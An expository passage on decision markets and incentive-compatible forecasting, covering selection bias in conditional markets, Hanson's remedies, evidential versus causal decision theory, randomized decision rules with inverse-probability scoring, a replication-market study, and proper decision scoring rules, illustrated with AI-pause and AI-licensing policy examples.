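Besides inflating prices, this can give a worse option the highest price, as Dynomight's third step shows. One coin is plain and has a 60% chance of heads. The other is a trick coin with a 59% chance of being the kind that always lands heads; otherwise, it always lands tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. Someone who had to choose now should pick the plain coin. But if other traders may discover which kind of trick coin it is, a contract on it is a very good bet. If it always lands heads, its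 price will rise and the contract will pay a dollar. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund.

The discovery doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose the market ends up favouring the wrong coin with probability e, whichever kind the trick coin is. The trick coin's contract is then worth

0.59(1 − e) / [0.59(1 − e) + 0.41e]

which is 93 cents if e is 0.1, and still above 60 cents if e is 0.48. The two coins are so close that even a market barely better than guessing reverses their order.

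Finally, Dynomight offers a theorem to show that no change in the payments can fix this. The payout may depend in any way on what the trader paid, the final price and the outcome, as long as the trader gets a refund whenever the final price is below some threshold. Suppose two traders agree on how likely a refund is and on everything that might happen if the bet goes ahead, but disagree about how the coin would land in the cases that end in a refund. Under any such payout formula, each bid has the same expected return for both traders, so they bid the same amount. But they disagree about the coin's overall chance of heads, so their bids cannot reveal what each of them believes that chance to be.

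The theorem is sound, and its logic resembles Othman and Sandholm's proof that no payment can reward honesty about an option nobody will test. It shows that a price cannot be trusted as an estimate of what an option would do. That does not establish that futarchy fails, because a government that only wants to pick the better option just needs the prices to rank the options correctly. The argument that prices can rank them wrongly depends on the coin example.

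Several readers objected to that case. Suppose a trader who believes that a coin has a 40% chance of heads accidentally pushes its price from 40 to 51 cents just before the market closes. The organizer will now flip the coin, but nobody has discovered anything good about it, so the trader should sell. Betting on what other people will find out is profitable only while their bids determine which option is chosen. On this view, whoever moves an option into first place has to consider how good it really is. Dynomight accepted this for a trader who knows they are making the last bid, but worried that everyone would then wait until the final seconds. The objection also concerns only the selection effect, so a trader can still gain by steering the choice.

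### The coins on a real market

Bolton Bailey turned the thought experiment into a market on Manifold, a forecasting site where people trade with play money. The organizer would reveal the trick coin's nature 24 hours before the close, then flip the coin with the higher price and cancel the other market. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in the site's newsletter, reports that traders fairly quickly pushed the trick coin to about 90%, although everyone knew its chance of heads was 59%. In the formula above, a price of 90 cents corresponds to a 14% chance that the market would favour the wrong coin even after the reveal. Another user created derivative markets to try to close the gap, but it remained.

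The experiment confirms that traders price in what they expect to learn before the choice. This didn't make the choice worse, because by the close everyone knew what the trick coin was and the better coin had the higher price. Waiting for the reveal gave an 84% chance of heads overall, far better than flipping either coin straight away. The 90% price would have misled only someone who acted on it before the reveal.

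The newsletter accepts that the market's prices were not meaningful probabilities but calls the set-up artificial. It compares it to gerrymandering, a real defect of elections that careful design can limit. It objects that real policies don't come with exact odds, that the organizer had planned to reveal decisive information before the market closed, and that the market alone determined the choice. The second objection is the least convincing for AI policy, because a government may well expect the results of a safety test or an investigation before it decides.

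Dynomight then designed a version in which the choice itself can go wrong. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once and the organizer flips the leading coin. If it is 2, the organizer reveals what the trick coin is. Nothing happens on any other number. The close and the reveal are therefore equally likely to come first.

Suppose the trick coin leads until the reveal. Half the time, the market closes before the reveal, and the organizer flips the coin without knowing what it is. The other half of the time, the organizer flips it only if it always lands heads, which has probability 0.59. The contract is then worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents, so the trick coin does lead, as assumed. It would also lead against a plain coin with a 73% chance of heads. The organizer would then give up a 73% chance of heads for a 59% chance whenever the market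 closed before the reveal.

### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both versions produce badly biased prices and that basing decisions on a naive reading of them would be a mistake, but he disputes how much this matters. The bias arises only if traders set the prices, new information then appears, and the decision maker then uses that information to choose. Hanson advises avoiding that sequence. He had known of the problem since at least 2002, when the slides for his talk *Conditional Markets* listed "decision selection bias" among the difficulties.

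Hanson's remedies go back to a 2006 paper. People with access to the decision maker's information should be free to trade, so that prices reflect their knowledge before the choice. The decision maker should also announce the decision just before making it, so that traders need not worry that the choice will be made later, based on news they don't yet have. If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would run a market just before each possible date and include the option of waiting to decide later.

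The "wait" option works well in the pause example. Before any warning signs appear, the government could compare three forecasts: 12% if it pauses now, 18% if it rules out a pause, and about 16% if it waits and then acts as in the table. Its choice can't be evidence about the warning signs, because nobody has seen any yet. A government that sees large drawbacks in pausing might reasonably decide to wait, knowing how much extra risk it was accepting.

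Hanson also thinks that serious distortion is uncommon. His post *Decision Selection Bias* describes a board that knows exactly what a company's shares would be worth if it kept or dismissed the chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The board picks the better option, and traders price each one by averaging over the cases in which the board would pick it. For one deliberately unfavourable relation between the two values, traders price the shares higher if the executive stays, even though their own information implies a higher expected value if the executive is dismissed. Hanson then varies the relation and finds that such reversals are rare overall.

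That survey of cases gives little reassurance about a safety policy, because a pause does the most good when the danger is greatest. A sensible government will therefore pause mostly in dangerous times. In the table, a pause cuts the risk by ten percentage points after warning signs and by five otherwise. A government could reasonably consider a pause justified only if it cut the risk by more than seven points. It would then pause only after warning signs, which would produce the extreme forecasts of 40% and 10%.

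### Private information and slipping dates

Letting insiders trade is harder in AI policy than in a company. The relevant knowledge may be classified intelligence or a developer's unpublished test results, and an official who traded on it would reveal part of it through the price. Insiders may also want to mislead other traders. Manifold tested a market with such an insider when its users played a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors against a trader called Tumbles, using a decision market to choose each move. Tumbles chose his move before each market opened and could bet in that market until 12 hours before it closed. Manifold's users won 4–3, but that could easily be luck.

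If insiders stay out of the market, the government has to promise to ignore what they know, and even rare exceptions can make the forecasts misleading. Suppose the government promises to follow the market, which currently favours no pause. Everyone expects it to break the promise only when secret warning signs appear, and then only one time in ten. It would follow the market 98% of the time and pause the other 2%, always after warning signs. The conditional forecasts of risk would therefore be 40% with a pause and 17% without. These forecasts would still favour no pause, even though pausing would cut the risk from 18% to 12%.

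Dates cause similar trouble because a legislature can postpone a vote until after an incident or an election, and a court can suspend a rule. The "wait" option covers a delay that the government chooses, but not one that events force on it. Careful wording helps with choices that someone else makes. When critics pointed out that Tesla's chief executive might leave for reasons unrelated to the board's judgment, Hanson answered that the market should be about whether the board approves his dismissal, because the board controls that. By the same reasoning, a forecast for an AI agency should concern an order that the agency issues on a stated day, rather than whether a pause is in force by the end of the year. This approach fails if the people who asked for the forecast lose control of the decision before that day.

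In early 2026 a critic of futarchy argued that a market can create a selection effect even without insiders. Suppose each trader has some evidence about how dangerous AI is, and all of them expect a pause to win only if the evidence is bad. A win for the pause is then a sign that AI is dangerous, and a trader who prices the pause purely by its effect loses money. The shared expectation can sustain itself even if it began with no basis.

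However, the closing prices may already reflect the traders' combined clues, in which case traders learn nothing more from the market's choice. A trader who realizes that others have overestimated the risk under a pause could also profit by buying until the pause wins. But this trader needs a lot of money and must be confident that nobody will reverse the trade before the close. The coin experiment cannot resolve this question, because its organizer announced the decisive fact to everyone.

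### Do these markets implement evidential decision theory?

The exchange overlaps with an old dispute in philosophy about which probability a rational person should use when choosing an act. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected outcome given that one performs it, calculated from P(Y|A). Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best expected outcome, calculated from P(Y|do(A)).

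The standard test is Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) traces its first appearance in print to the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. A player may take a closed box alone, or both it and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. Players who take one box win $990,000 on average, and players who take both win $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

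Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare this with the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. Here the usual evidential advice not to smoke looks foolish, because abstaining cannot remove the lesion.

Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. Suppose traders bet on a Newcomb player's winnings conditional on each choice, and bets on the choice the player doesn't make are refunded. Traders will price taking one box at about $990,000 and taking two at about $11,000, so a player who follows the market will take one box. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) proves that a decision maker who learns by repeating whatever has gone well before also ends up following evidential decision theory.

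Hanson replied to the critics that traders and decision makers should use the same kind of conditional probability, and declined to say which kind. He has also suggested that decision makers should use whichever kind wins bets. But the refund rule determines which kind wins. Even a trader who believes in causal decision theory has to price the contract by P(Y|A), because the contract pays out only when A happens. The trader's profits therefore result from how the contract settles and are not evidence about how a government should choose.

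The philosophical dispute matters less for most policy choices than the forum arguments suggest. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger points out that evidential and causal decision theory conflict only when a person's causal and evidential beliefs differ. The "tickle" defence of evidential decision theory holds that people who examine their own beliefs and desires already have the evidence that their act would otherwise provide. Other philosophers have used models of deliberation to argue that this defence fails in Newcomb's problem, but Huttegger makes a modest case that it works for some kinds of deliberation.

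A government deciding on a pause is well placed to use this defence because it knows whether it has seen warning signs. If it has, the risk is 40% with a pause and 50% without. If it hasn't, the figures are 5% and 10%. Both theories recommend the pause in either case. The misleading figures of 29% and 11% come from forecasters who don't know the government's reasons. Even a government that follows evidential decision theory should not use them, because they leave out what it knows.

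The dispute does affect a decision maker whose choice is still evidence about the world given everything else the decision maker knows. For example, two governments might reason so similarly that each can treat its own decision to pause as a sign that the other will pause too, although neither can influence the other. Evidential decision theory, unlike causal decision theory, would count the other government's expected pause as a benefit of pausing.

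Philosophers disagree about whether such cases occur. José Luis Bermúdez has examined the proposed real-life examples of Newcomb's problem, found that none qualifies, and challenged his opponents to describe one in full. *When to take one box, when to take two* rejects the view that the problem cannot be realized. Whether the two governments are such a case depends on whether either can still learn anything from the resemblance in their reasoning once it has examined its own reasons for pausing.

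## Choosing at random so that every forecast can be scored

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility proof covers only deterministic decision rules, so it does not apply to a decision maker who chooses partly at random. If the government might adopt voluntary reporting (policy B) even when the forecast for it is bad, a forecaster who misstates B's prospects risks a worse score.

Chen and colleagues built a payment scheme on this idea. The government publishes a decision rule with full support, meaning that every option has some chance of being chosen whatever the forecasts are. For example, it might give the policy with the better forecast a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05. After the forecaster reports, the government draws a policy with those probabilities and adopts it, even if it had the worse forecast. Three years later, the government scores the forecast for the adopted policy in the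 usual way and divides the score by the probability that policy had in the draw.

The division cancels the effect of the draw. Let q be the probability of drawing A, and let s(A) and s(B) be the scores that the forecaster expects if the government adopts A or B. The expected payment is then

q × s(A)/q + (1 − q) × s(B)/(1 − q) = s(A) + s(B)

This is what the forecaster would expect to score in two separate forecasting contests, one for each policy, if both policies were certain to be tested. Since q has dropped out, the forecaster cannot gain by shifting the odds of the draw. The report for each policy affects only that policy's term, s(A) or s(B), and under any strictly proper scoring rule, only an honest report maximizes that term. The same argument works for any number of options.

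In the earlier policy example, the forecaster's beliefs are 0.6 for licensing (A) and 0.2 for voluntary reporting (B). With the Brier score, honesty compares as follows with the lie that scored best under the max rule.

| Report for A | Report for B | Chance of adopting A | Expected payment if A | Expected payment if B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.95 | −0.25 | −3.20 | −0.40 |
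| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −9.80 | −0.17 | −0.65 |

The lie understates A by 0.5, so it now lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.5² = 0.25, whatever the draw probabilities are.

Choosing at random lowers the government's chance of success slightly, from 0.6 to 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.58, and the government has to multiply B's score by twenty. If it cuts B's probability to 1%, its chance of success falls by only 0.004, but it has to multiply B's score by a hundred. Choosing at random also gets the government an honest forecast for B, which Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule could not provide, so it learns how much licensing improves on voluntary reporting. It can also keep a symmetric score, so it doesn't have to write its goals into the payment.

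Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant favours certain questions, students will prepare for those and neglect the rest. But if the assistant might mark any question, and divides the mark by the chance of picking that question, each student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had marked the whole exam.

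The scheme also fixes the incentives in decision markets, which no scoring formula could do under the max rule. In the solar and wind example, if the company gives the less promising option a 5% chance, a trader who honestly corrects solar's price expects to gain 2/9 instead of nothing, because the market pays twenty times as much in the rare case that the company invests in solar. A trader who pretends that wind can't make a profit now expects to lose 0.32. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for a single trade. As in an ordinary prediction market, someone who trades repeatedly may still gain by misleading others and correcting them later.

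Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed contracts for such a market. A contract on B pays out if the government adopts B and three years pass without a serious incident. It gives no refund if the government adopts A. The payout is $1 divided by the probability of drawing B, so a 5% probability gives a payout of $20. A trader who puts B's chance of success at 0.2 therefore values the contract at 0.05 × 0.2 × $20, or $0.20, so the price can again serve as a forecast.

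### When full support is necessary

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market needs full support to be strictly proper. The reasoning is the same as in Othman and Sandholm's proof. If some set of final prices gives B no chance of being chosen, traders who disagree only about B expect the same payment as each other from every report.

They also describe every payment that does work. In the simplest case, the designer chooses a strictly convex curve G, as for an ordinary scoring rule, and pays

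G(f) − f × G′(f), added up over all the options, plus y × G′(f)/q for the adopted option

where q is now the probability that the adopted option had in the draw. The first part depends only on the reports, so the forecaster receives it whatever happens. Only the part that depends on the outcome needs dividing. This gives the designer some freedom, but it doesn't remove the extreme payments. With the Brier score's curve and a forecast of 0.2 for B, the payments for success and failure under B differ by 0.6 × 20 = 12 however the designer arranges them.

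According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), honesty returns exactly when the decision maker commits to full support and corrects the scores in this way. That is right for markets, but with a single forecaster the decision maker can exclude an option after certain isolated forecasts, although forecasts arbitrarily close to them still require full support. In the formula, this exception occurs when G′(f) is zero at the forecast for B. There is then nothing to divide, so the government can rule B out. For the curve G(p) = p², which comes from Othman and Sandholm's success bonus, this happens only when the forecaster gives B no chance of success.

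Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception has practical use, but the same formula, more helpfully, lets the government lower the chance of choosing B as B's forecast falls. With G(p) = p², a success under B adds 2f/q to the payment. If the government sets q to f/4, for example, a forecast of 0.2 gives B a 5% chance, a forecast of 0.02 gives it a 0.5% chance, and a success adds 8 in either case. A lone forecaster will be honest about a nearly hopeless policy even though the government almost never adopts it.

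The government doesn't have to publish its rule beforehand. It can read the final forecasts and then pick any probabilities above zero, as long as it draws an option with those probabilities and divides each score by the probability of the option drawn. Forecasters only need to believe that it will do this. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that in a market only the last trader could know the probabilities anyway. The asymmetric rule doesn't let the government pick probabilities freely after reading the forecasts.

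### Removing the selection effect

A random draw also keeps forecasts from reflecting the reasons for a choice. If the government pauses AI training with a fixed probability of 5%, whether or not warning signs have appeared, a pause is not evidence of warning signs. In the pause example, the risk of an incident given a pause is then 12%, the same as if someone imposed a pause from outside. Hanson accepts that prices conditional on random decisions have no decision selection bias.

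Usually, though, the probabilities depend on the final prices, which can reflect news that arrives after a trader has bet. Randomizing a little is then not enough by itself. Dynomight's trick coin, for example, has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads. Suppose the organizer reveals whether it is, then flips the leading coin with probability 0.95. In a market with refunds, a contract on the trick coin is still worth about 96 cents, because the organizer will rarely flip it unless it always lands heads. Wang and Pfeiffer's contract is worth 0.59 × 0.95 × (1/0.95), or 59 cents.

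Dividing by the probability works even when the government acts on private information. Suppose it pauses with probability 0.9 after warning signs and 0.1 otherwise, as in the earlier table, and draws lots in each case. Incidents still follow 29% of pauses, but the forecaster's best report is 12% because the score is divided by 0.9 for pauses after warning signs and by 0.1 for pauses without them. The government must eventually disclose which probability it used, which would reveal whether it had seen warning signs.

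### Acting against the forecasts

The scheme sometimes obliges the government to adopt a policy that it has just learned is bad. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the decision maker may end up with its least preferred option. This does little harm on average if the worst option is merely disappointing, but even a 1% chance of drawing it may be unacceptable if it could lead to a catastrophe. The government can remove such an option before the draw, but then it has no tested forecast for that option. With rival forecasters, the government may be able to limit the draw to acceptable options without giving up as much.

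Ruberry (2013), in *Prediction Markets*, concludes that decision markets are "useful, if imperfect", because they can raise the chance of a good choice without guaranteeing one. Their usefulness depends on what the decision maker already knew. A government that would otherwise have tossed a coin between A and B raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.58. A government that would have chosen licensing anyway lowers its chance from 0.6 to 0.58 and gets only a better estimate of the difference.

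It is also doubtful that the government would follow the random draw as promised. Once the forecasts are in, all it gains from honouring an unwelcome draw is a reputation that may help the next time it needs forecasters. In a 2011 paper, Chen and colleagues wrote of a project manager who must risk hiring the slower of two developers: "This is simply not credible behavior". They thought that decision markets would probably need a more credible design before anyone used them in practice.

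A forecaster can have some doubt about the promise and still do best by being honest. Suppose the forecaster in the policy example expects that when the government draws the policy with the worse forecast, it will sometimes adopt the other policy instead and pay as if it had drawn that one. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as the forecaster thinks the government would honour at least about 43% of those draws. Below that, the forecaster expects to earn more by putting both forecasts near 0.3, with B slightly ahead. If the two policies are almost equally good and both more likely to fail than to succeed, any doubt at all makes steering profitable, but choosing the worse policy then does little harm.

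Ruberry suggests that altruistic traders might make the lottery unnecessary, so the decision maker could often just take the best option. Teschner and colleagues found little manipulation, which is weak evidence for this.

Another difficulty is that many decision makers could not state their probabilities. A cabinet that argues its way to a decision has no probability to divide the score by. It can avoid this problem by keeping the lottery separate from its ordinary decision. With probability 0.1, the government tosses a coin between A and B, adopts the winner and pays the forecaster twenty times the score for that forecast. Otherwise, it decides however it likes and pays nothing for accuracy. Each policy has a 5% chance of being chosen by the coin and scored, so the expected payment is again s(A) + s(B). If the government always picks A when it decides for itself, its chance of success is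 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, which is again 0.58. The drawback is that A's score is now also multiplied by twenty, and nine times out of ten the forecaster earns nothing for accuracy.

### Large payments and limited budgets

Rare draws make the payments volatile. If the government draws B with its 5% chance and no serious incident follows, an honest forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of 0.2 scores −12.8. If B had only a 1% chance of being drawn, the score would be −64. The standard deviation of the honest forecaster's score is about 1.3 when B's chance of being drawn is 5% and 2.9 when it is 1%. It would be only 0.26 if the government could test both policies and their outcomes were independent.

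A fixed fee can ensure that the forecaster never owes money, but it doesn't make the payments less variable. The guarantee of honesty assumes a risk-neutral forecaster, but a risk-averse one can narrow the gap between the payments for success and failure under B by moving the forecast for B towards 0.5. The incentive to do this grows as B becomes less likely to be drawn.

Chen and colleagues propose a rule called approx-max for a decision maker with a fixed budget. It gives each option the smallest probability that the budget can cover and adds the remaining probability to the best option. Suppose a market using the Brier score opens at 0.5 for both policies and closes at 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. If the government adopts B and an incident follows, the government owes the traders −0.04 − (−0.25) = 0.21, divided by the probability it had given B. A budget of 4.2 therefore allows it to give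 B a 5% chance, while a 1% chance would require a budget of 21. The rule gives no chance to an inferior option whose price never moved, so the government would have to add a small minimum probability to preserve full support.

A rarely drawn option carries a larger payment to make up for its lower probability, so in theory traders have as much reason to study it as a likely one. But they may not want to tie up money for years on a bet that will probably be void. One proposed solution is to sell tickets that pay a dollar only if the draw selects the rare option. If that option has a 5% chance of being drawn, a ticket should cost about 5 cents, and a trader could use it as collateral instead of a whole dollar. Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts are similar, with 20 cents buying a claim to $20. Buyers pay in advance, so the market never has to collect a debt from them, but buyers usually lose what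 they paid even when their forecast was good.

It is also unclear how well such a market would combine its traders' information. Chen and colleagues show that results about ordinary prediction markets carry over if a trader's information about one option has no bearing on the others, but they leave open what happens when it does. Evidence about AI policy would often bear on several options. For example, a finding that new models are more dangerous than expected would change the forecasts for both licensing and voluntary reporting.

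### Acting on a random few of many markets

An organization with many decisions to make can get forecasts for all of them by running randomized trials on only a few. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* proposes collecting designs for a hundred randomized trials and opening a market on the result of each. The organizer then picks five at random, runs those trials and pays the traders who predicted correctly. It refunds the bets on the other 95 and uses their prices as forecasts of what those trials would have found. Traders have a reason to take every market seriously because they don't know which trials the organizer will run.

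This also eases the problem of tied-up money. If the organizer announces that it will settle only one of a thousand markets, a trader can use the same dollar to back a bet in each, since at most one bet can lose.

However, refunds make it cheaper to manipulate prices. Suppose a company would profit from a particular decision and bids up the price that supports it. If only one market in twenty settles, the company expects to lose a twentieth of what it would lose on the same bets in an ordinary market, and traders who bet against it expect a twentieth of the usual profit. Multiplying the stakes by twenty restores the expected loss and profit, but someone has to guarantee the larger payments. The design is also less useful to a government facing one large choice about AI than to a foundation considering a hundred similar grants.

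### A decision market for replicating experiments

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) put inverse-probability payments into practice, using a decision market to choose which published experiments to repeat. Their team included Yiling Chen and Thomas Pfeiffer, who had worked on the theory. The candidates were 41 social science studies published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2015 and 2018, all with participants recruited through Mechanical Turk. Over two weeks in November 2021, 162 researchers traded on whether one main finding from each study would replicate, meaning that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Each trader started with tokens worth $50.

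The traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the remaining 17 chosen at random. A correct share paid one token if the study was among the 24 at the extremes, 17/2 = 8.5 tokens if it was chosen at random, and nothing if the team did not repeat it. A correct share therefore had an expected value of one token whichever group the study fell into, so traders could not gain by pushing a study into or out of the extreme groups. Holzmeister and colleagues note that without the random draw, traders would have had reason to trade only on the studies most likely to be selected.

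On average, the repeat experiments had 3.5 times as many participants as the originals. Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. Market prices had implied average success rates of 87% and 30% for these groups. Neither of the two randomly chosen studies replicated, although their prices were around 63%, judging by the published averages. Two studies are too few to show whether traders were less careful about the middle of the ranking.

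Across all 26 studies, the correlation between price and outcome was 0.51. Holzmeister and colleagues had expected about 0.67, and they call the evidence suggestive because it missed their strict threshold for statistical significance. An unpaid survey of the same researchers before trading began did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.48. The survey's average Brier penalty was 0.202 and the market's was 0.188, but the difference was not statistically significant. Holzmeister and colleagues therefore suggest that a simple poll may be a cheaper way to choose studies.

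The project shows that researchers can run such a market and that its prices are informative. It had no comparison group trading without the random draw, so it cannot show whether the larger payments made anyone more honest. Randomizing was also easier to justify here than it would be for policy decisions, because an unnecessary replication wastes some money but does not put a bad policy into effect.

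## Paying for the recommendation instead of the forecast

A government that only wants to know which policy to adopt can ask the forecaster to recommend one and offer a stake in the result. Chen and colleagues suggest that the company choosing between solar and wind energy offer one expert a percentage of the profit and ask which investment to make. The expert then wants the most profitable investment, and the company can follow the advice every time instead of drawing lots.

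Suppose the government promises the forecaster a payment of 1 if three years pass without a serious incident, whichever policy it adopts. The forecaster expects a payment of 0.6 on average under licensing (A) and 0.2 under voluntary reporting (B), and so recommends A. The payment doesn't depend on any forecast, so the forecaster gains nothing by giving a false one. But the government learns only that the forecaster thinks A is better. The forecaster would have given the same advice if its estimates had been 0.06 and 0.02.

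Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out how much the decision maker can learn beyond the recommendation without giving the forecaster a reason to recommend a worse option. In their model, the decision maker gives every outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and wants the option with the highest expected utility. The forecaster recommends an option and states the probability of each of its possible outcomes. The decision maker takes that option, observes the outcome and pays the forecaster according to a formula fixed beforehand. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the formula a proper decision scoring rule if the forecaster can never expect a higher payment than it gets by recommending the best option and forecasting its outcomes honestly.

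### Only the expected utility

A proper decision scoring rule can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and that option's expected utility, not about anything else that might follow, such as the variance of the result or the probability of a particular outcome.

Paying for accuracy again favours predictable options, and even a small accuracy payment can lead the forecaster to recommend the worse of two close options. Suppose a disaster has a utility of 0, a mild incident 0.5 and no incident 1. Policy C is certain to produce a mild incident. Policy D has a 51% chance of no incident and a 49% chance of disaster, so its expected utility is slightly higher, at 0.51 against 0.50. The government pays the utility of the outcome plus w times a Brier score scaled to run from 0 to 1. The forecaster then expects 0.50 + w from C and about 0.51 + 0.75w from D, and will recommend C if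 w is above 0.04. A smaller w would still lead to the wrong recommendation for some closer pair of policies. A proper rule must therefore pay an honest forecaster equally for any two recommendations with the same expected utility.

The rest of the proof shows that the forecaster can then misdescribe the outcomes for free. Consider three beliefs about a recommended policy:

- a mild incident is certain
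- no incident and disaster are equally likely
- there is a 50% chance of a mild incident, a 25% chance of no incident and a 25% chance of disaster

All three beliefs have an expected utility of 0.5, so an honest forecaster expects the same payment, V, under each. The last belief is an equal mixture of the other two, so V is also the average of what forecasters holding those two beliefs would expect if they reported the last one instead. Because the rule is proper, neither can expect more than the V they expect from honest reporting, so both must expect exactly V. A forecaster who is certain of a mild incident therefore loses nothing by reporting a 25% chance of disaster.

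The version of the asymmetric rule for more than two outcomes has this defect, and the theorem shows that no other formula avoids it when the decision maker maximizes expected utility. The defect disappears if success and failure are the only outcomes, because the expected utility then determines the probability of success.

### Buying shares in the outcome

Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that, leaving aside some edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule gives or sells the forecaster shares in the decision maker's utility. Each share pays, say, one dollar per unit of utility. A forecaster who owns shares wants the decision maker to take the best option, and the number of shares they choose to buy reveals what they think a share is worth.

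Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule is a sale of this kind. With f for the reported chance of success and y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, its payment can be written as

2fy − f²

This is the result of buying 2f shares for a total of f². The price starts at zero and rises by 50 cents with each share, so a forecaster who believes the chance of success is p buys until the price reaches p and ends up with 2p shares. The figures for the two policies match those calculated earlier.

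| Recommendation | Shares bought | Cost | Expected payout | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reported as 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| B, reported as 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| B, reported as 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.21 |

Exaggerating B's prospects means paying up to 70 cents for shares worth 20 cents each.

The prices must not depend on which policy the forecaster recommends, since a discount on B's shares would give the forecaster a reason to recommend B. The earlier adjustment for the expense of licensing meets this condition, because it has the same effect as selling shares, at the usual prices, in a utility that is 0.1 higher under B.

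The decision maker can otherwise choose any schedule in which the price rises with the number of shares, and can give some shares away first. Free shares help when every option is unlikely to succeed. If two policies have success chances of 0.05 and 0.02, an honest forecaster earns only 0.0021 more under the asymmetric rule for recommending the better one. One free share adds 0.03 to that difference.

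Shares also deal with the selection effect. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow the decision maker to learn something privately before acting, so the forecaster recommends a plan that covers each thing the decision maker might learn. Suppose the government that may see warning signs before deciding on a pause regards the burden of a pause as equal to seven percentage points of risk. After warning signs, a shareholder expects 0.60 − 0.07 = 0.53 from a pause and 0.50 without one. If there are no signs, the figures are 0.88 and 0.90. The shareholder therefore recommends pausing only after warning signs, which is the right plan, even though the conditional forecasts under that plan would make the pause look harmful.

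### How large a share

A forecaster may have to do expensive research before giving useful advice. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a decision maker who knows neither what the forecasters could find out nor what it would cost them. They look for the payment that minimizes worst-case regret. Regret here is how far the decision maker falls short of what it could have achieved by directing the research itself with full knowledge of the costs. With a single forecaster, the best payment is half of the gain over an uninformed choice. With n forecasters, each gets 1/(n + 1) of the gain, so a decision maker with nine forecasters keeps a tenth.

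No government would pay a forecaster half the value of preventing an AI disaster. A government can offer much less if it knows that the research costs little compared with what the research is worth. If the forecaster is an AI model in training, the payment is only a number in the training signal, so a large share costs no more than a small one.

A fixed share also directs research better than shares sold at rising prices. Suppose A's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, A is the better policy in both cases, and the forecaster could find out which chance is correct. The finding wouldn't change the government's choice, but under the asymmetric rule it would raise the forecaster's expected payment from 0.36 to (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. With one fixed share, the expected payment is 0.6 with or without the research, so the forecaster has no reason to investigate. Oesterheld and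 Conitzer report that fixed shares are the only payments that elicit the best option without sometimes making irrelevant research more attractive than relevant research. However, fixed shares don't reveal how good the option is.

Fixed shares are a problem when utilities can be negative. After a disaster, a forecaster with a fixed share would owe the government money, probably more than the government could collect.

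### Several shareholders

If several forecasters each know something relevant, the decision maker has to pay each of them using a proper decision scoring rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove this for any forecaster whose information could still lead to any conclusion about the options, whatever the others have reported. So nobody may sell shares short, that is, bet that the chosen policy will do badly.

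Short sellers help an ordinary market by bringing down prices that are too high, but in a decision market, someone who profits from failure wants the decision maker to choose the option most likely to fail. Someone who is pessimistic about an option and can only own shares does better by recommending a different one. The trader in the solar and wind example had to lie about wind to profit from a correction. If the trader instead held a share of the profits, it would be worth 2/5 if the company chose wind and only 1/3 if it chose solar, so the trader would want the company to know that solar was overrated.

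But the decision maker can no longer pay people according to how much they change its mind. Suppose a forecaster might discover either something that overturns the choice or something that leaves it unchanged. If both discoveries imply the same expected utility and the same beliefs about what the other forecasters know, the forecaster must expect the same payment for reporting either. People with nothing to contribute also expect to profit from free or cheap shares, so a government can't let everyone take part, as a prediction market does, and has to decide beforehand who deserves shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing each person's payment on how much the decision maker would pay in advance for what that person might know.

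The restriction does not apply to a forecaster who can no longer affect the choice. Once the government has committed to A on one forecaster's advice, it can pay a second forecaster by an ordinary Brier score for a detailed forecast of what will happen under A. The second forecaster then has reason to report the full range of probabilities honestly, which a lone adviser does not. This arrangement fails if the two forecasters share their earnings, or if the government might abandon A after reading the second forecast, because the second forecaster could then influence the choice.

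### Preferences that no payment can serve

A government may judge options by a standard other than expected utility, the usual one. Chen and colleagues determine for which standards a payment can get a forecaster to recommend the best option. The decision maker ranks the possible probability distributions over outcomes, and the forecaster knows which distribution each option would produce. A payment that always elicits the preferred option exists exactly when some convex function represents the ranking, giving a higher number to whichever distribution the decision maker prefers. Under such a function, a mixture of two distributions never gets a higher number than the better of the two.

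Maximizing expected utility meets this condition, but a strict limit on risk does not. A government would be applying such a limit if it chose the policy with the highest chance of success among those with less than a 1% chance of disaster.

| Policy | Chance of success | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0 |
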